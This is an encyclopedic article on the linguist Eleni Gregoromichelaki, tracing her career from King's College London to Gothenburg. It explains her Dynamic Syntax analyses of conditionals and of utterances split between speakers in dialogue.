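# Eleni Gregoromichelaki: career and work, from Dynamic Syntax at King's College London to the University of Gothenburg

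## Education, posts and collaborators

Eleni Gregoromichelaki is a linguist who studies how people produce and understand language in conversation. She is Professor of Linguistics at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, in a department (FLoV) that also covers philosophy and the theory of science. She is also an associate researcher at the university's Centre for Linguistic Theory and Studies in Probability (CLASP), according to its page *Eleni Gregoromichelaki*. She trained at King's College London and describes herself as a Research Fellow there in *About me*, on her website.

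Her work crosses the usual boundaries between syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Syntax is the study of how words combine into phrases and sentences, semantics is the study of what words and their combinations mean, and pragmatics is the study of what people get across by using them in a particular situation. In "Can you open the window?", for example, syntax covers the order of the first two words, which marks the sentence as a question. Semantics covers its literal meaning, which is an enquiry about the hearer's ability. Pragmatics covers the implied message that the speaker wants fresh air and expects the hearer to do something about it.

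For most of her career she has worked in Dynamic Syntax (DS), a grammar in which each word is an instruction for building a representation of meaning, step by step, in the order people hear the words. Its founders objected that most formal grammars describe finished sentences and leave out how people speak and understand in real time. They wanted to include that process in the grammar, so that knowing a language would mean being able to interpret speech in context. *The first Dynamic Syntax conference*, LAGB's announcement of a meeting in London in April 2017, describes the approach this way.

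### Training at King's

Gregoromichelaki took an MSc in Computational Linguistics and then a PhD in Linguistics, both at King's. Her research there was on "psycholinguistically realistic grammars", according to *Eleni Gregoromichelai* (sic), a profile from EUTOPIA, an alliance of European universities. These are grammars that fit what psychologists know about how people process speech. Her MSc dissertation was *The dynamics of relative clauses in modern Greek* (2002), and her doctoral thesis, on sentences with "if", was *Conditionals in dynamic syntax* (2006). Both are listed in the references of Kempson, Cann and colleagues (2016), *Language as Mechanisms for Interaction*. She later argued that if-clauses behave grammatically much like relative clauses, such as "who smokes" in "John, who smokes, left".

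Ruth Kempson was the central figure in the Dynamic Syntax group, which belonged to the Philosophy Department at King's. She had taught semantics at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London from 1970 to 1998 before moving to King's, and had been a Fellow of the British Academy since 1989. King's College London's *Professor Ruth Kempson* traces the framework to her work with the logicians Wilfried Meyer-Viol and Dov Gabbay. The three published the founding book, *Dynamic Syntax*, in 2001, about a year before Gregoromichelaki finished her MSc.

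The earliest paper in Gregoromichelaki's *Publications* also dates from 2002. She wrote it with Kempson and M. Otsuka for a symposium on logic and language in Pécs, Hungary. It examines how word order in verb-final languages, which put the verb at the end of the clause, affects the reading of indefinites like "a student" and quantifiers like "every". A hearer of such a language meets most of the nouns before the verb that relates them, so these languages are an obvious place to test a theory of word-by-word understanding.

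The list has no other entries until 2007, the year after her thesis. That year Kempson, Andrew Gargett and Gregoromichelaki published an account of clarification requests, the short questions (such as "Billy?") that a listener asks to check what a speaker meant. It was her first listed paper on conversation, and most of her work since has been on the same subject.

### The dialogue project

Much of that work came out of "The Dynamics of Conversational Dialogue" (DynDial), a three-year project funded by Britain's public funder of social science, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC, grant RES-062-23-0962). A job advertisement of November 2007, Queen Mary University of London's *fyi -- computational linguistics, London* (2007), sets out the plan. The Philosophy Department at King's and the Computer Science Department at Queen Mary ran the project jointly, with Kempson as principal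 investigator and Meyer-Viol and Patrick Healey of Queen Mary as co-investigators. The main subject was ellipsis, the omission of words that a hearer can recover from context, and especially how turns in conversation break up into fragments that different people supply.

The advertised job gives an idea of the project's methods. The new researcher would help annotate two existing collections of conversation, marking where people use what someone else has said. The researcher would also extend an existing prototype computer model of dialogue, based on Dynamic Syntax, to handle split utterances, in which one person begins a stretch of speech and another continues it, and fragments that answer questions. There would also be experiments with a text-chat tool to find out at what points one speaker can take over from another.

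The post at Queen Mary was due to start in January 2008, and the project ran until 2011, although Queen Mary University of London's *Current research projects* gives its start as 2009. The advertisement does not list Gregoromichelaki among the investigators, but she worked on the project from King's and acknowledges the grant in a note to her chapter *Conditionals in Dynamic Syntax* (Gregoromichelaki, 2010). Her publication list has two entries from before 2008 and nineteen from 2008 to 2011.

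In *Ruth Kempson*, Kempson also mentions that the group had funding from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a project called "Dialogue Matters".

### The people she writes with

DynDial needed people who could build grammars, write software and run experiments, and most of Gregoromichelaki's regular co-authors were part of it. She is the sole author of six of the nearly sixty entries on her publication list. Kempson, who calls the whole enterprise a team effort, is a co-author on about two thirds of them. This much co-authorship makes it hard to say which ideas are Gregoromichelaki's own, except in the papers she wrote alone, which include the chapter on conditionals, a study of Greek pronouns and a piece on quotation in dialogue.

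Healey, who helped direct the project, was on the Queen Mary side, as were Christine Howes and the computational linguist Matthew Purver. In 2009 the three of them and Gregoromichelaki published a corpus study of split utterances in recorded conversation. The next year Purver led a paper with her on context, speech acts and grammar, and in 2014 the two wrote a chapter on split utterances with Julian Hough for a book about computer systems that generate language. Howes also led a study, published in 2013 with Healey and Gregoromichelaki, of what leads people to finish one another's sentences.

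According to her CV (Howes 2024), Howes had written her doctoral thesis on compound contributions (another name for split utterances) and repair (how people fix trouble in speaking or understanding during conversation). She has run experiments on live text chat, applied machine learning to consultations between therapists and patients, and used formal grammars, especially Dynamic Syntax. She has been one of Gregoromichelaki's most frequent co-authors since 2008, and the two later became colleagues again in Sweden.

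Gregory Mills was also at Queen Mary in 2010, when he and Gregoromichelaki wrote two papers on how people negotiate a joint task and what part their intentions play in it. He later worked at the University of Groningen. In 2022 they worked with Howes and Vladislav Maraev on a study of laughter in communication that passes through an AI system, and in 2025 the pair published an article on AI and language use.

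Arash Eshghi received his doctorate from Queen Mary in 2011 and moved to Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. He helped build DyLan, a program that parses sentences according to Dynamic Syntax. He has written with Gregoromichelaki about ellipsis and, in 2015, about the feedback listeners give while someone is still talking.

Two other collaborators, Ronnie Cann and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis, came to the work from grammar. Cann, of the University of Edinburgh, wrote a second book-length account of the theory with Kempson and Lutz Marten in 2005, and has written with Gregoromichelaki and Kempson about ellipsis and speech that never forms a full sentence. Chatzikyriakidis took his doctorate at King's in 2010 with a thesis on clitics, the short unstressed pronouns that attach to a verb, in four dialects of Modern Greek. Gregoromichelaki published a study of Greek clitics in 2013. She and Chatzikyriakidis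 also worked with Kempson on how Greek speakers share utterances, which is a useful comparison with English because Greek marks a noun's grammatical role much more visibly.

Two books came out of this circle. *Semantics: An Introduction to Meaning in Language* (Cambridge University Press, 2009), by Cann, Kempson and Gregoromichelaki, is a general textbook on linguistic meaning and the most accessible of her works for newcomers to the field. *The Dynamics of Lexical Interfaces* (2011), which she edited with Kempson and Howes, collects research for specialists on how the information that individual words carry contributes to grammar and interpretation. Its chapters include Cann's on English auxiliary verbs, such as "have" and "will", and Gregoromichelaki's on her analysis of conditionals.

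### Germany and the move to Gothenburg

After DynDial, her career is easiest to follow through the affiliations on her papers, which give institutions but not job titles. In 2013 she still listed only King's, for instance in *A dynamic perspective on left-right asymmetries* (Gregoromichelaki, 2013), the study of Greek clitics. By 2016 she also had an affiliation with the University of Osnabrück in north-western Germany. The 2016 paper by Kempson and colleagues lists one of her unpublished manuscripts under Osnabrück, and *Ellipsis in Dynamic Syntax* (Kempson, Gregoromichelaki and colleagues, 2017), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, gives both King's and Osnabrück beside her name.

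In 2017 she taught courses in Osnabrück's Cognitive Science Department and gave a seminar at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, where she also taught in 2018 and 2019. One of her Düsseldorf courses covered advanced methods in formal semantics, including the logic of time and possibility and the analysis of sentences as descriptions of events.

Her contacts with Gothenburg began well before her post there. Gregoromichelaki's *Talks and presentations* lists invited talks in the city in 2009, at CLASP in March 2017 and at the Philosophy Department in March 2019. Some of her co-authors also arrived before her. Howes moved from London to the department in 2014, as Havström reports in *New leadership at the Department of Philosophy, Linguistics and Theory of Science*, and Chatzikyriakidis was at Gothenburg by 2020.

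The date of her own move is known only approximately. Her affiliations are Düsseldorf and King's in both the April 2020 manuscript of *Completability vs (In)completeness* (Gregoromichelaki, Mills and colleagues, 2020) and *Affordance competition in dialogue* (Gregoromichelaki, Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues), a paper for a July 2020 conference. If those bylines were up to date, she moved no earlier than that summer. She gave a two-hour seminar in Gothenburg, *Affordances for syntax and semantics* (Gregoromichelaki, 2020), on 2 December 2020, but she had spoken there as a guest before, so the seminar is only weak evidence that she had moved by then.

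The latest possible date for her arrival is less certain. In 2022 she published a paper with Howes and Staffan Larsson, in a volume honouring the linguist Lars Borin, arguing for a dialogue branch of Språkbanken, the Swedish national language bank. Howes and Larsson are both listed under Gothenburg in SemDial's *DubDial Proceedings*, which Gregoromichelaki edited with Hough and John Kelleher after a workshop in August 2022. The joint paper about a Swedish institution suggests that she had arrived by then, but this is weak evidence because the group's members have always written together across several universities.

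Her recent publications include more work with Gothenburg colleagues and more on computing. The University of Gothenburg's *Eleni Gregoromichelaki* lists a 2024 dataset of the inferences people draw from dialogue, with ten co-authors, and a 2025 paper with Alexander Berman and Catharina Parai on how a decision-support system for spinal surgery should explain itself to clinicians.

Her third book, *Types and the Structure of Meaning: Issues in Compositional and Lexical Semantics*, with Chatzikyriakidis, Robin Cooper and Peter Sutton, also appeared in 2025. It is about type theories, formal systems that sort meanings into kinds and so determine which can combine with which. It covers both how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence and what the meaning of a single word consists of. One chapter is on polysemy, in which one word has several related senses. "Book", for instance,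 can refer to a physical object or to its content, and a reader can call a book both heavy and badly argued in one sentence. The chapter explains why such cases give semanticists a reason to assign words a richer internal structure than simpler theories allow. Cooper, an emeritus professor at Gothenburg, is the main author of Type Theory with Records, a system that represents meanings as structured lists of typed fields. Gregoromichelaki and her colleagues have combined it with Dynamic Syntax.

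## Dynamic Syntax and her analysis of conditionals

Gregoromichelaki's 2006 thesis and her 2011 chapter both apply Dynamic Syntax to conditionals, which linguists have long found hard to classify. Much of the chapter's data comes from the thesis.

### Building a meaning word by word

In Dynamic Syntax, a hearer parses a sentence by building a tree that shows how the parts of its meaning combine, not the order of its words. Each point in the tree, or node, holds a piece of meaning and a label for its type. Type e covers individuals such as John, type t covers propositions, which are true or false, and type e → t covers predicates, which combine with an individual to make a proposition. A question mark before a type indicates a requirement that something of that type appear at the node before the parse ends. A pointer marks the node under construction.

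Gregoromichelaki starts with the sentence "John upset Mary", as does *Topic, Focus and The Structural Dynamics of Language* (Kempson, Cann and Kiaer 2003). Before the first word, the tree is a single node with the requirement ?Ty(t), because the hearer expects a proposition. General rules split this requirement in two by adding a subject node with ?Ty(e) and a predicate node with ?Ty(e → t), and the pointer moves to the subject node. "John" supplies the meaning John', which meets the requirement there, and the pointer moves to the predicate node.

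The entry for "upset" works like a line of computer code. If the pointer is at a node that requires a predicate, the parser adds the verb's meaning, Upset', creates an object node with ?Ty(e) and moves the pointer there. Otherwise it aborts. "Mary" then fills the object node. All the words are now in place, so the meanings combine from the bottom of the tree upwards. Upset' applies to Mary' to give a predicate, and the predicate applies to John':

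Upset'(Mary')(John')

A string of words is grammatical if some sequence of steps like these uses every word and leaves no requirement unmet. Dynamic Syntax has no other level of sentence structure, so it has to use tree growth to explain everything that other theories explain with such a level.

A hearer often meets a word before its role is clear. In "Mary, John upset", the hearer cannot tell at first whether Mary did something or had something done to her. The parser therefore puts Mary' at an unfixed node, which belongs somewhere under the top node but has no exact place yet. "John" and "upset" build their parts of the tree as before and leave an empty object node. The unfixed node merges with it, giving the same tree as for "John upset Mary".

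A pronoun has a clear place in the tree, but its content is open. In "John ignored Mary. He upset her", "he" puts a placeholder (a metavariable) at the subject node, and the context must supply its replacement, here John'. The replacement can also come from the sentence under construction, as in "John thinks that he is clever".

The last device, LINK, connects two trees that share a piece of meaning. In "John, who smokes, left", the parser starts a second tree from the John' node and requires John' to appear somewhere in it. "Who" supplies the copy, and the two trees together mean that John left and John smokes. An unfixed node must be placed within its own tree and cannot cross a LINK. Kempson and colleagues use this restriction to explain why nobody says "Mary, I dislike the man that married". "Mary" would have to go inside the relative clause, which is a separate tree. Linguists call such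 closed-off clauses islands.

### Equal or subordinate?

A logician may treat "if p, then q" as two sentences of equal rank joined by a connective, much like "p and q". Grammarians have traditionally taken the main clause as primary and the if-clause as an addition to it. Gregoromichelaki compares if-clauses with clauses joined by "and" and with relative clauses to find out which view is right.

Clauses joined by "and" can share a subject, as in "John bought the newspaper and sold the milk", but clauses joined by "if" cannot, so "John bought the newspaper if sold the milk" is ungrammatical. A single question word can also serve two clauses joined by "and", as in "Who did John dislike and Mary love?", but "Who did John dislike if Mary saw?" is ungrammatical. If-clauses are also islands, so a speaker cannot turn "John will fire Mary if she calls Bill" into a question about Bill by saying "Who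 will John fire Mary if she calls?" That question is as bad as "Who did John see the man who shot?", where the missing piece belongs in a relative clause.

These tests show that "if" does not join clauses of equal rank, but they are less informative about how an if-clause attaches. Haegeman, Lander and Schönenberger report in *Adverbial clauses* that clauses with "while" in the sense of "whereas" also fail the shared-subject test, although they think these clauses attach much more loosely than clauses of time.

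An if-clause can come before or after the main clause, as in "If John shouts, Mary gets upset" and "Mary gets upset if John shouts", whereas a relative clause normally has to follow the noun it describes. In this respect if-clauses behave more like a verb's arguments (its subject and objects), and they obey the same limits when they move. "Mary called the man who will be hired if John leaves" cannot become "If John leaves Mary called the man who will be hired" and keep its meaning. Gregoromichelaki concludes that an if-clause is a kind of relative clause that attaches to an argument of the main clause, but the main clause has no visible argument for it to attach to.

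### If-clauses as descriptions of situations

She treats the hidden argument as a situation, a part of a possible world. Following other work in formal semantics, she gives verbs an extra slot for the situation they describe. "Mary laughs" becomes Laugh'(Mary')(s), or "Mary laughs in situation s". Context usually fills the slot, but an if-clause can fill it instead. In the thesis she used the slot only when a sentence needed it, but in the chapter she always includes it because that is simpler.

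Other semanticists had already proposed that if-clauses limit the situations a sentence is about. Gregoromichelaki contributed a procedure that builds this meaning word by word. Dynamic Syntax already represented "every man" as the term τ, x, Man'(x), which stands for an arbitrary man, so anything true of him is true of all men. Her procedure uses the same kind of term for situations.

In "If John cries, Mary laughs", the general rules first create a node that requires a situation. The entry for "if" can apply only at such a node. It starts a second tree, LINKs it to the node, and puts in it a τ and a new variable, s, for the situation of the coming clause. "John cries" adds Cry'(John')(s). This does not assert that John cries, because s is not any particular situation, so the formula only describes a kind of situation. Combining it with τ gives a term for every situation in which John cries:

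τ, s, Cry'(John')(s)

The parser copies this term across the LINK into the situation slot of the main tree. "Mary laughs" then completes the proposition:

Laugh'(Mary')(τ, s, Cry'(John')(s))

A final rule spells out what τ means:

Cry'(John')(α) → Laugh'(Mary')(α)

The formula means that all situations in which John cries are situations in which Mary laughs. The symbol α is short for a longer τ term, which stands for the arbitrary situation and records both clauses so that later sentences can refer back to it. The arrow is the logician's "if", which makes a statement false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. It comes from τ, as it does in "Every man cries", and not from any single word in the sentence. The logician's connective therefore appears in the final meaning even though the grammar never gives the two clauses equal status.

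She includes a further placeholder, R, in the description so that "all situations" does not mean every conceivable one, which would be too strong. Context replaces R with whatever makes a situation relevant. For example, someone who says "If John cries, Mary laughs" may be thinking only of John's usual tantrums, not of times when he cries at a funeral.

### One entry for "if", several routes

The entry for "if" works at any node that requires a situation. A parse can reach such a node in several ways, all of which Dynamic Syntax already used to handle nouns.

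An if-clause at the start of a sentence can begin at an unfixed node, which explains the two readings of "If John cries Sue believes that he just pretends". If the node merges with the situation slot of "he just pretends", Sue has one general belief, that John's crying is always fake. If it merges with the slot of "believes", the sentence means that whenever John cries, Sue believes he is pretending.

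In "John cries if he is upset", the main clause is nearly complete when the parser reaches "if", but its situation slot contains only a placeholder. The parser opens an unfixed node just below the slot, builds the if-clause's term there and merges the node with the slot. The final tree is the same as for "If John is upset he cries". The main proposition is incomplete without a situation, so the hearer finishes interpreting the if-clause before the main clause, even when the if-clause comes second.

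Unfixed nodes also help explain pronouns that come before the phrase they depend on. In "If her child is late from school, every mother is upset", "her" stands for each mother in turn, but the hearer reaches it before "every mother". The pronoun is a placeholder that can stay unresolved while the if-clause has no fixed position. A pronoun in the main clause can also depend on a phrase in the if-clause, as in "If every choice is an opportunity, it's also a sacrifice". Some linguists had denied that both directions are possible. Gregoromichelaki credits her thesis with the evidence that they are, and the chapter repeats only a few of its examples.

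In *Two positions for Russian conditional clauses*, Kasenov and Paramonova (2024) discuss a close Russian parallel to the sentence about mothers. It means "Every mother gets upset if her son misbehaves", with the if-clause first. "Her" can stand for each mother, but not if the speaker adds *to*, an optional particle a little like "then". Kasenov and Paramonova conclude that *to* marks a higher position for the if-clause, where "her" can't depend on the subject. This use of pronouns in Russian therefore depends on how the if-clause attaches, which fits an account with more than one route.

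"If you are thirsty, there is beer in the fridge" is harder to explain, because the beer is there whether or not anyone is thirsty. The if-clause gives the circumstances in which the beer is worth mentioning. Gregoromichelaki analyses these "relevance" conditionals in the same way as sentences like "As for Mary, Tom adores her". The opening phrase gets its own tree, a LINK connects it to the main tree, and its content must appear again in the main tree. An if-clause analysed this way serves as background to the main clause.

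English gives little sign of which route a hearer takes, apart from intonation, so she turns to Afrikaans. In Afrikaans main clauses, as in German and Dutch ones, the verb normally comes second, after a single word or phrase. Two word orders are possible after the if-clause:

- *As jy my nodig het, ek is by die kantoor* ("If you need me, I am at the office")
- *As jy my nodig het, is ek by die kantoor* ("If you need me, am I at the office")

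The speaker can mean "I am at the office anyway, in case you need me" with *ek is* but not with *is ek*. In the *is ek* order, the if-clause counts as the first item before the verb, and Dynamic Syntax handles such items with an unfixed node. In the *ek is* order, the if-clause stands outside the main clause, as she would expect if a LINK connects them. The judgements come from native speakers and first appeared in the thesis. German behaves the same way, according to examples Kasenov and Paramonova take from the linguist Philipp Weisser.

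The LINK allows the relevance reading but does not produce it. The if-clause's term still has to fill the main clause's situation slot, which literally gives "In all situations in which you are thirsty, there is beer in the fridge", and the hearer has to infer the rest. The reading also isn't tied to one position in every language. The Russian for "If you are hungry, there is soup on the stovetop" is acceptable with or without *to*.

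A final route covers if-clauses after a pause, as in "I'll work in my office, if the home computer breaks down". The context has already supplied a situation, which the if-clause confirms or narrows down, much as the name does in "He cries, Bill". Gregoromichelaki used similar reasoning in her 2013 study of Greek pronouns. Greek speakers can say "John him you-love" or "him you-love John" for "You love John". A name at the start can set up the context for the pronoun, but a name at the end can only confirm whom the pronoun refers to. So a speaker who wants to contrast what each sibling got for Christmas has to put the names first.

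### Haegeman's two kinds of if-clause

Liliane Haegeman, a linguist at Ghent University, had argued in *Conditional Clauses* (2003) that there are two structurally different kinds of if-clause, which she calls event conditionals and premise conditionals. "If it rains we will all get terribly wet and miserable" is an event conditional, in which the rain leads to the soaking. "If it's going to rain, as you say, let's stay at home" is a premise conditional, in which the if-clause repeats something already said as background for a suggestion. In her analysis, event clauses attach inside the main clause and lack the layer of structure that marks a clause as an assertion, a question or a command. Premise clauses attach outside the main clause and have that layer.

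Gregoromichelaki replies that no grammatical test reliably separates the two. For evidence, she cites her thesis and work by Benjamin Shaer, which the chapter does not repeat. She holds, for example, that both kinds allow a speaker to move an object to the front of the if-clause. Haegeman (2019), in *Conditional clauses as adverbial clauses*, still disagrees, and rejects "If these exams you don't pass, you won't get the degree" but accepts "If roses you don't like, why not plant anemones instead?" The disagreement is partly about which sentences speakers accept, and the chapter alone cannot settle it.

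Gregoromichelaki explains the difference in meaning by inference. For example, someone who says that two and eleven makes thirty might get the reply "If two and eleven makes thirty, you need more work on maths". Following the linguist Eun-Ju Noh, she takes the if-clause to mean "if you say or believe that two and eleven makes thirty". Her formula then applies as usual, since all situations in which you believe this are ones in which you need more work on maths.

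She also rejects John Haiman's view that if-clauses are always topics, meaning background for the main statement. An if-clause can be the new information in an answer. For example, someone asked what would motivate John to shave might reply that he always does "if his mother is coming to visit".

Haegeman has since revised her division, and she and her colleagues now separate clauses that give background for the content of the main clause from clauses that comment on the act of saying it, such as "If you don't mind my saying so". In Dutch, background clauses can fill the first position in the sentence, directly before the verb, but comments on the speech act cannot. The Afrikaans examples in Gregoromichelaki's chapter show the same division, since the *is ek* order rules out the relevance reading but still allows a reading that echoes an earlier remark. The revised theory is still structural,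 however, and places comments on the speech act outside sentence grammar.

The Russian evidence supports Gregoromichelaki on one point. Kasenov and Paramonova find two positions for if-clauses, but event, premise and relevance conditionals can all occur with *to*, so position and meaning do not correspond as Haegeman's approach would predict. This result does not confirm Dynamic Syntax in particular, because Kasenov and Paramonova work in a different framework.

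"John left when Mary claimed that Bill left" has two readings: John left when Mary spoke, or he left at the time when, according to her, Bill left. With "if" in place of "when", the condition can only be that Mary made the claim. Gregoromichelaki writes this difference into the entry for "if", which fixes the position of the situation variable at once, while "when" leaves its variable unfixed. Her account describes the difference correctly but treats it as a fact about one word. Haegeman's theory has the advantage of deriving more from one principle. In *The syntax of conditional clauses*, she derives the difference from a movement inside the if-clause and uses the same movement to explain why objects cannot go to the front. Gregoromichelaki objects that movement theories need special restrictions to keep "if" and "when" apart, whereas it is normal for individual words to develop their own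 quirks.

Her account leaves a lot to pragmatic inference. The hearer must work out which situations are relevant, whether the if-clause gives a cause or echoes a remark, and why the speaker mentions the beer. She describes the formula as a minimal skeleton for such reasoning to fill out, and refers readers to a paper then in preparation with Gunnar Björnsson for the reasoning itself. She also sets aside tense and modality, so she does not fully analyse sentences like "If John had cried, Mary would have laughed" in the chapter.

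In 2016 Kempson and colleagues, including Gregoromichelaki, returned to a kind of example they credit partly to the thesis. A speaker says "Mary will come to Burbage for sure, and with the dogs" and then adds "if you look after them". Mary is coming in any case, and the condition applies only to her bringing the dogs. The if-clause has to attach to the fragment "with the dogs", which is not a sentence.

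## Grammar for dialogue: utterances shared between speakers

The remark about Burbage and the dogs is a one-person version of an exchange between three people. Alex says "We're going to", Hugh adds "Burbage, where Auntie Ann lives", Eliot asks "with the dogs?" and Hugh replies "if you look after them". When Alex started the sentence, nobody could have known that it would end with a condition. Gregoromichelaki and her colleagues use split utterances like this one to argue that a grammar has to cover conversation directly.

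People can take over from each other almost anywhere in a sentence. In a conversation from the British National Corpus (BNC), a large collection of British speech and writing, one speaker says "I need a a" and another supplies "mattock", so the break falls between an article and its noun. Kempson and colleagues also give the question "Which unit are we thinking we should", where a second speaker adds "axe?", the verb whose object is "which unit".

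### Links that cross between speakers

In their most complex example, A begins "Has every female gymnast handed in", B adds "her blood sample?" and A continues "or even any of the saliva kits?"

"Handed in" needs an object, which B supplies. B's "her" stands for each gymnast in turn, so it depends on A's "every female gymnast". This kind of dependence normally works only within a sentence. If someone says "Every female gymnast has arrived" and then, as a new sentence, "Her blood sample is in the fridge", "her" has to refer to some particular woman. So B's words make sense only as part of the sentence A began.

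"Any" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a setting such as a question or a negation. "She has handed in any of the saliva kits" is ungrammatical, but "Has she handed in any of the saliva kits?" is fine. A's last words depend on what both people have said. The question form that permits "any" is in A's opening words, and "or" joins the new phrase to B's "her blood sample" as another thing the gymnasts might have handed in.

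None of the three turns about the gymnasts is a sentence, so a grammar that covers only finished sentences cannot analyse any of them separately. It could treat them as one sentence and ignore the change of speaker, but that fails for some exchanges. In another of the examples, A comes out of a smoking kitchen and admits burning it. B asks "Have you burnt" and A finishes with "Myself? No." The exchange is natural, but joining the two speakers' words gives "Have you burnt myself?", which is ungrammatical.

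Linguists who work with sentence grammars can reply that a grammar need not explain interruptions. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, many have separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real time, including slips and distractions. People may know how to form full sentences and still speak in pieces. Kempson and colleagues answer that split utterances aren't slips, because each continuation obeys the same rules of case, agreement and pronoun reference as a sentence from one speaker, and a grammar is supposed to explain those rules.

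### Unspoken sentences

Another way to keep the sentence as the basic unit is to treat a fragment as a full sentence that is mostly silent. Jason Merchant, a linguist at the University of Chicago, analyses short answers this way. Someone who answers "Who did you see in Burbage?" with "Him" builds a sentence like "Him I saw in Burbage" and pronounces only the first word. This explains why the answer is "him", not "he". Greek gives similar evidence. A Greek speaker who is asked whether Maria wrote the letter and means "No, I did" has to use *ego*, the subject form of "I", not *emena*, the object form.

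Kempson and colleagues accept that fragments have to take the right form, but they reject the idea that a silent sentence lies behind each one. The answer could also be "Him, in the afternoon", which isn't a single phrase that could move to the front together. "Mattock" is even harder to explain with a silent sentence, because its article is in someone else's turn. If a break can come between any two words, the theory needs a silent sentence behind every possible string.

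Fragments also take the right form when nobody has spoken yet. A German speaker who walks into a room, finds a woman lying on the floor and calls for a doctor says *den Arzt*, the object form, not *der Arzt*. This is also a problem for Jonathan Ginzburg's grammar of dialogue, which lists types of fragment and their uses but relies on earlier words to settle their form. Merchant proposes that the situation brings to mind a familiar script that includes the missing words. Merchant (2010) defends a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, which explains different kinds of fragment in different ways. Kempson and colleagues want a single explanation for all of them, which is simpler if it works but has to cover much more.

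### One set of steps for speaker and hearer

In Dynamic Syntax, speakers build the same kind of tree as hearers, using the same instructions from the same words. A speaker also has a goal tree, which represents what they want to say. Before uttering a word, the speaker tries out its instructions on the current tree and checks that the result can still grow into the goal tree. The goal tree only has to be one step ahead, so people can start talking before they know how the sentence will end.

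Hearers also look ahead, because the unmet requirements in the tree indicate what should come next. If all goes well, the speaker and hearer have the same partial tree at every word. A hearer who wants to say something can continue from that tree instead of beginning a new sentence.

When A stops after "handed in", the tree contains a term for every female gymnast, the meaning of the verb, and an empty object node, where the pointer is. B's "her" adds a placeholder, which the gymnast term in the same tree replaces. "Blood sample" then completes the object. A can extend the object with "or even any of the saliva kits" because the tree still belongs to a question.

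The burnt kitchen example is no harder to explain, because the trees contain meanings and not words. B's "you" puts the person A at the subject node. "Myself" must refer to whoever is speaking at that moment, and that person must also be the subject of the clause, so it works here because A is both.

For this to work, the grammar has to keep track of who is speaking at each word. In 2010 Purver, Gregoromichelaki, Meyer-Viol and Cann did this by putting the field lists of Type Theory with Records into the tree. The result was DS-TTR. After "the doctor", a simplified list is:

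[x : e, p : doctor(x)]

The first field introduces an individual, x, and the second adds the condition that x is a doctor. If A goes on to say "examined me", the list grows:

[x : e, p : doctor(x), y = A : e, q : examine(x, y)]

"Me" has become A, the speaker. Other fields record who says each word and to whom. Words add fields or make existing ones more specific, so a program can compare a partial list with the goal to check whether more words could still turn the list into the goal.

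### What "mhm" does

Listeners also contribute in smaller ways. In *Dialogue and Compound Contributions* (2014), Purver, Hough and Gregoromichelaki describe how people use words like "yeah" and "mhm" to ground what someone else has said, that is, to establish that both of them have understood it. In 2015, Eshghi, Howes, Gregoromichelaki, Hough and Purver built this kind of feedback into DS-TTR.

The parser already recorded the conversation as a graph. Each point is a state of the parse, and each link is a step from one state to the next. The graph includes possible steps that nobody has taken, ranked by probability. The 2015 model adds a pointer for each of the two people, marking how far they have shown they have got. Anything that both pointers have passed counts as shared.

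Suppose A says "The doctor", B says "mhm" and A continues "he examined me". After A's first words, only A's pointer has moved forward, because B hasn't yet reacted. "Mhm" brings B's pointer level with A's without adding to the description of the doctor. Both can now treat the reference to the doctor as settled, and A can go on to "he".

In the BNC conversation behind this example, B asks "Chorlton?" after "the doctor". A question like this changes the graph as well as the pointers. B goes back to the point where the doctor's identity was still open and starts a new branch, on which the doctor is Chorlton. A's reply, "Chorlton, mhm", brings the two pointers together on that branch, and A then continues the story. In *Action-Based Grammar*, Kempson, Cann and colleagues (2017) similarly describe clarification requests as moves back along the graph, which may lead to a path that had seemed less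 likely. They use the same mechanism for self-correction. If B is offering the name rather than asking about it, they treat "Chorlton" as a simple addition to "the doctor".

In this model, neither person has to represent "mhm" as an acknowledgement or "Chorlton?" as a request, or work out what the other believes.

### How often people do it

Before 2009 most of the evidence came from collections of individual examples, which couldn't show how common split utterances were. Purver, Howes and colleagues (2009), in *Split Utterances in Dialogue*, therefore went through 11,469 sentences from 53 BNC dialogues, including tutorials, meetings, medical appointments and casual talk. Three annotators marked whether each sentence had a complete ending, whether it continued an earlier one, and whether it repaired any earlier words. Their agreement, checked on three dialogues, was mostly good.

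They found 2,228 split utterances, or about 19% of the sentences. In 1,902 cases people continued their own words, often within a single turn, and in 326 cases (just under 3%) they continued someone else's. Only 111 of the continuations repaired what came before.

Howes, Purver and colleagues (2011) analysed the same material further in *On Incrementality in Dialogue*, with slightly revised counts. Of the 329 continuations by another person, 242 followed words that could have stood as complete, and many of these added a clause with "and", "but" or "or". The other 87 followed something incomplete, and in 52 of those the break fell inside a phrase, as in "a / mattock". Breaks of this kind between speakers occur only about once in every 220 contributions, but they show that people can take over in the middle of a phrase, and the grammatical argument depends on this.

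Pauses also affect who continues. After a silent pause, another person took over about as often as the original speaker did (20 cases against 19). After "er" or "erm", the original speaker continued in 35 cases and someone else in 12, which fits the idea that people use these sounds to keep their turn.

### Experiments with altered chat

Howes and colleagues also ran an experiment to see how a split utterance affects the people who hear it, which a corpus can't show. Sixty students, in groups of three, discussed by text chat which of three passengers to throw out of a sinking hot-air balloon. Every ten turns, the server cut one person's message in two near the middle. One of the two readers saw both halves under the sender's name, while the other saw one or both halves under the first reader's name. Only one student, who had taken part in an earlier experiment, knew that this might happen.

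Readers responded to 253 of the server's changes. They spent longer typing their next turns when the second half appeared under the wrong name, and deleted less of their own text when the halves seemed to come from two different people. Howes and colleagues suggest that a shared sentence makes its two apparent authors look like a coalition, so the reader puts less effort into arguing. Whether the cut fell inside a phrase made no measurable difference.

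That last result fits Dynamic Syntax, which predicts no extra difficulty when a break falls inside a phrase, but Howes and colleagues warn that the groups may have been too small to show an effect. The longer typing times could also have arisen because the change left the two readers with different ideas of who had spoken last. Howes and colleagues do not claim that the experiment decides between theories. The results also showed that people choose where to continue someone else's message. The first half was complete 74% of the time in real conversation, but only 38% of the time when the experiment cut a message at an arbitrary point and made another person seem to continue it.

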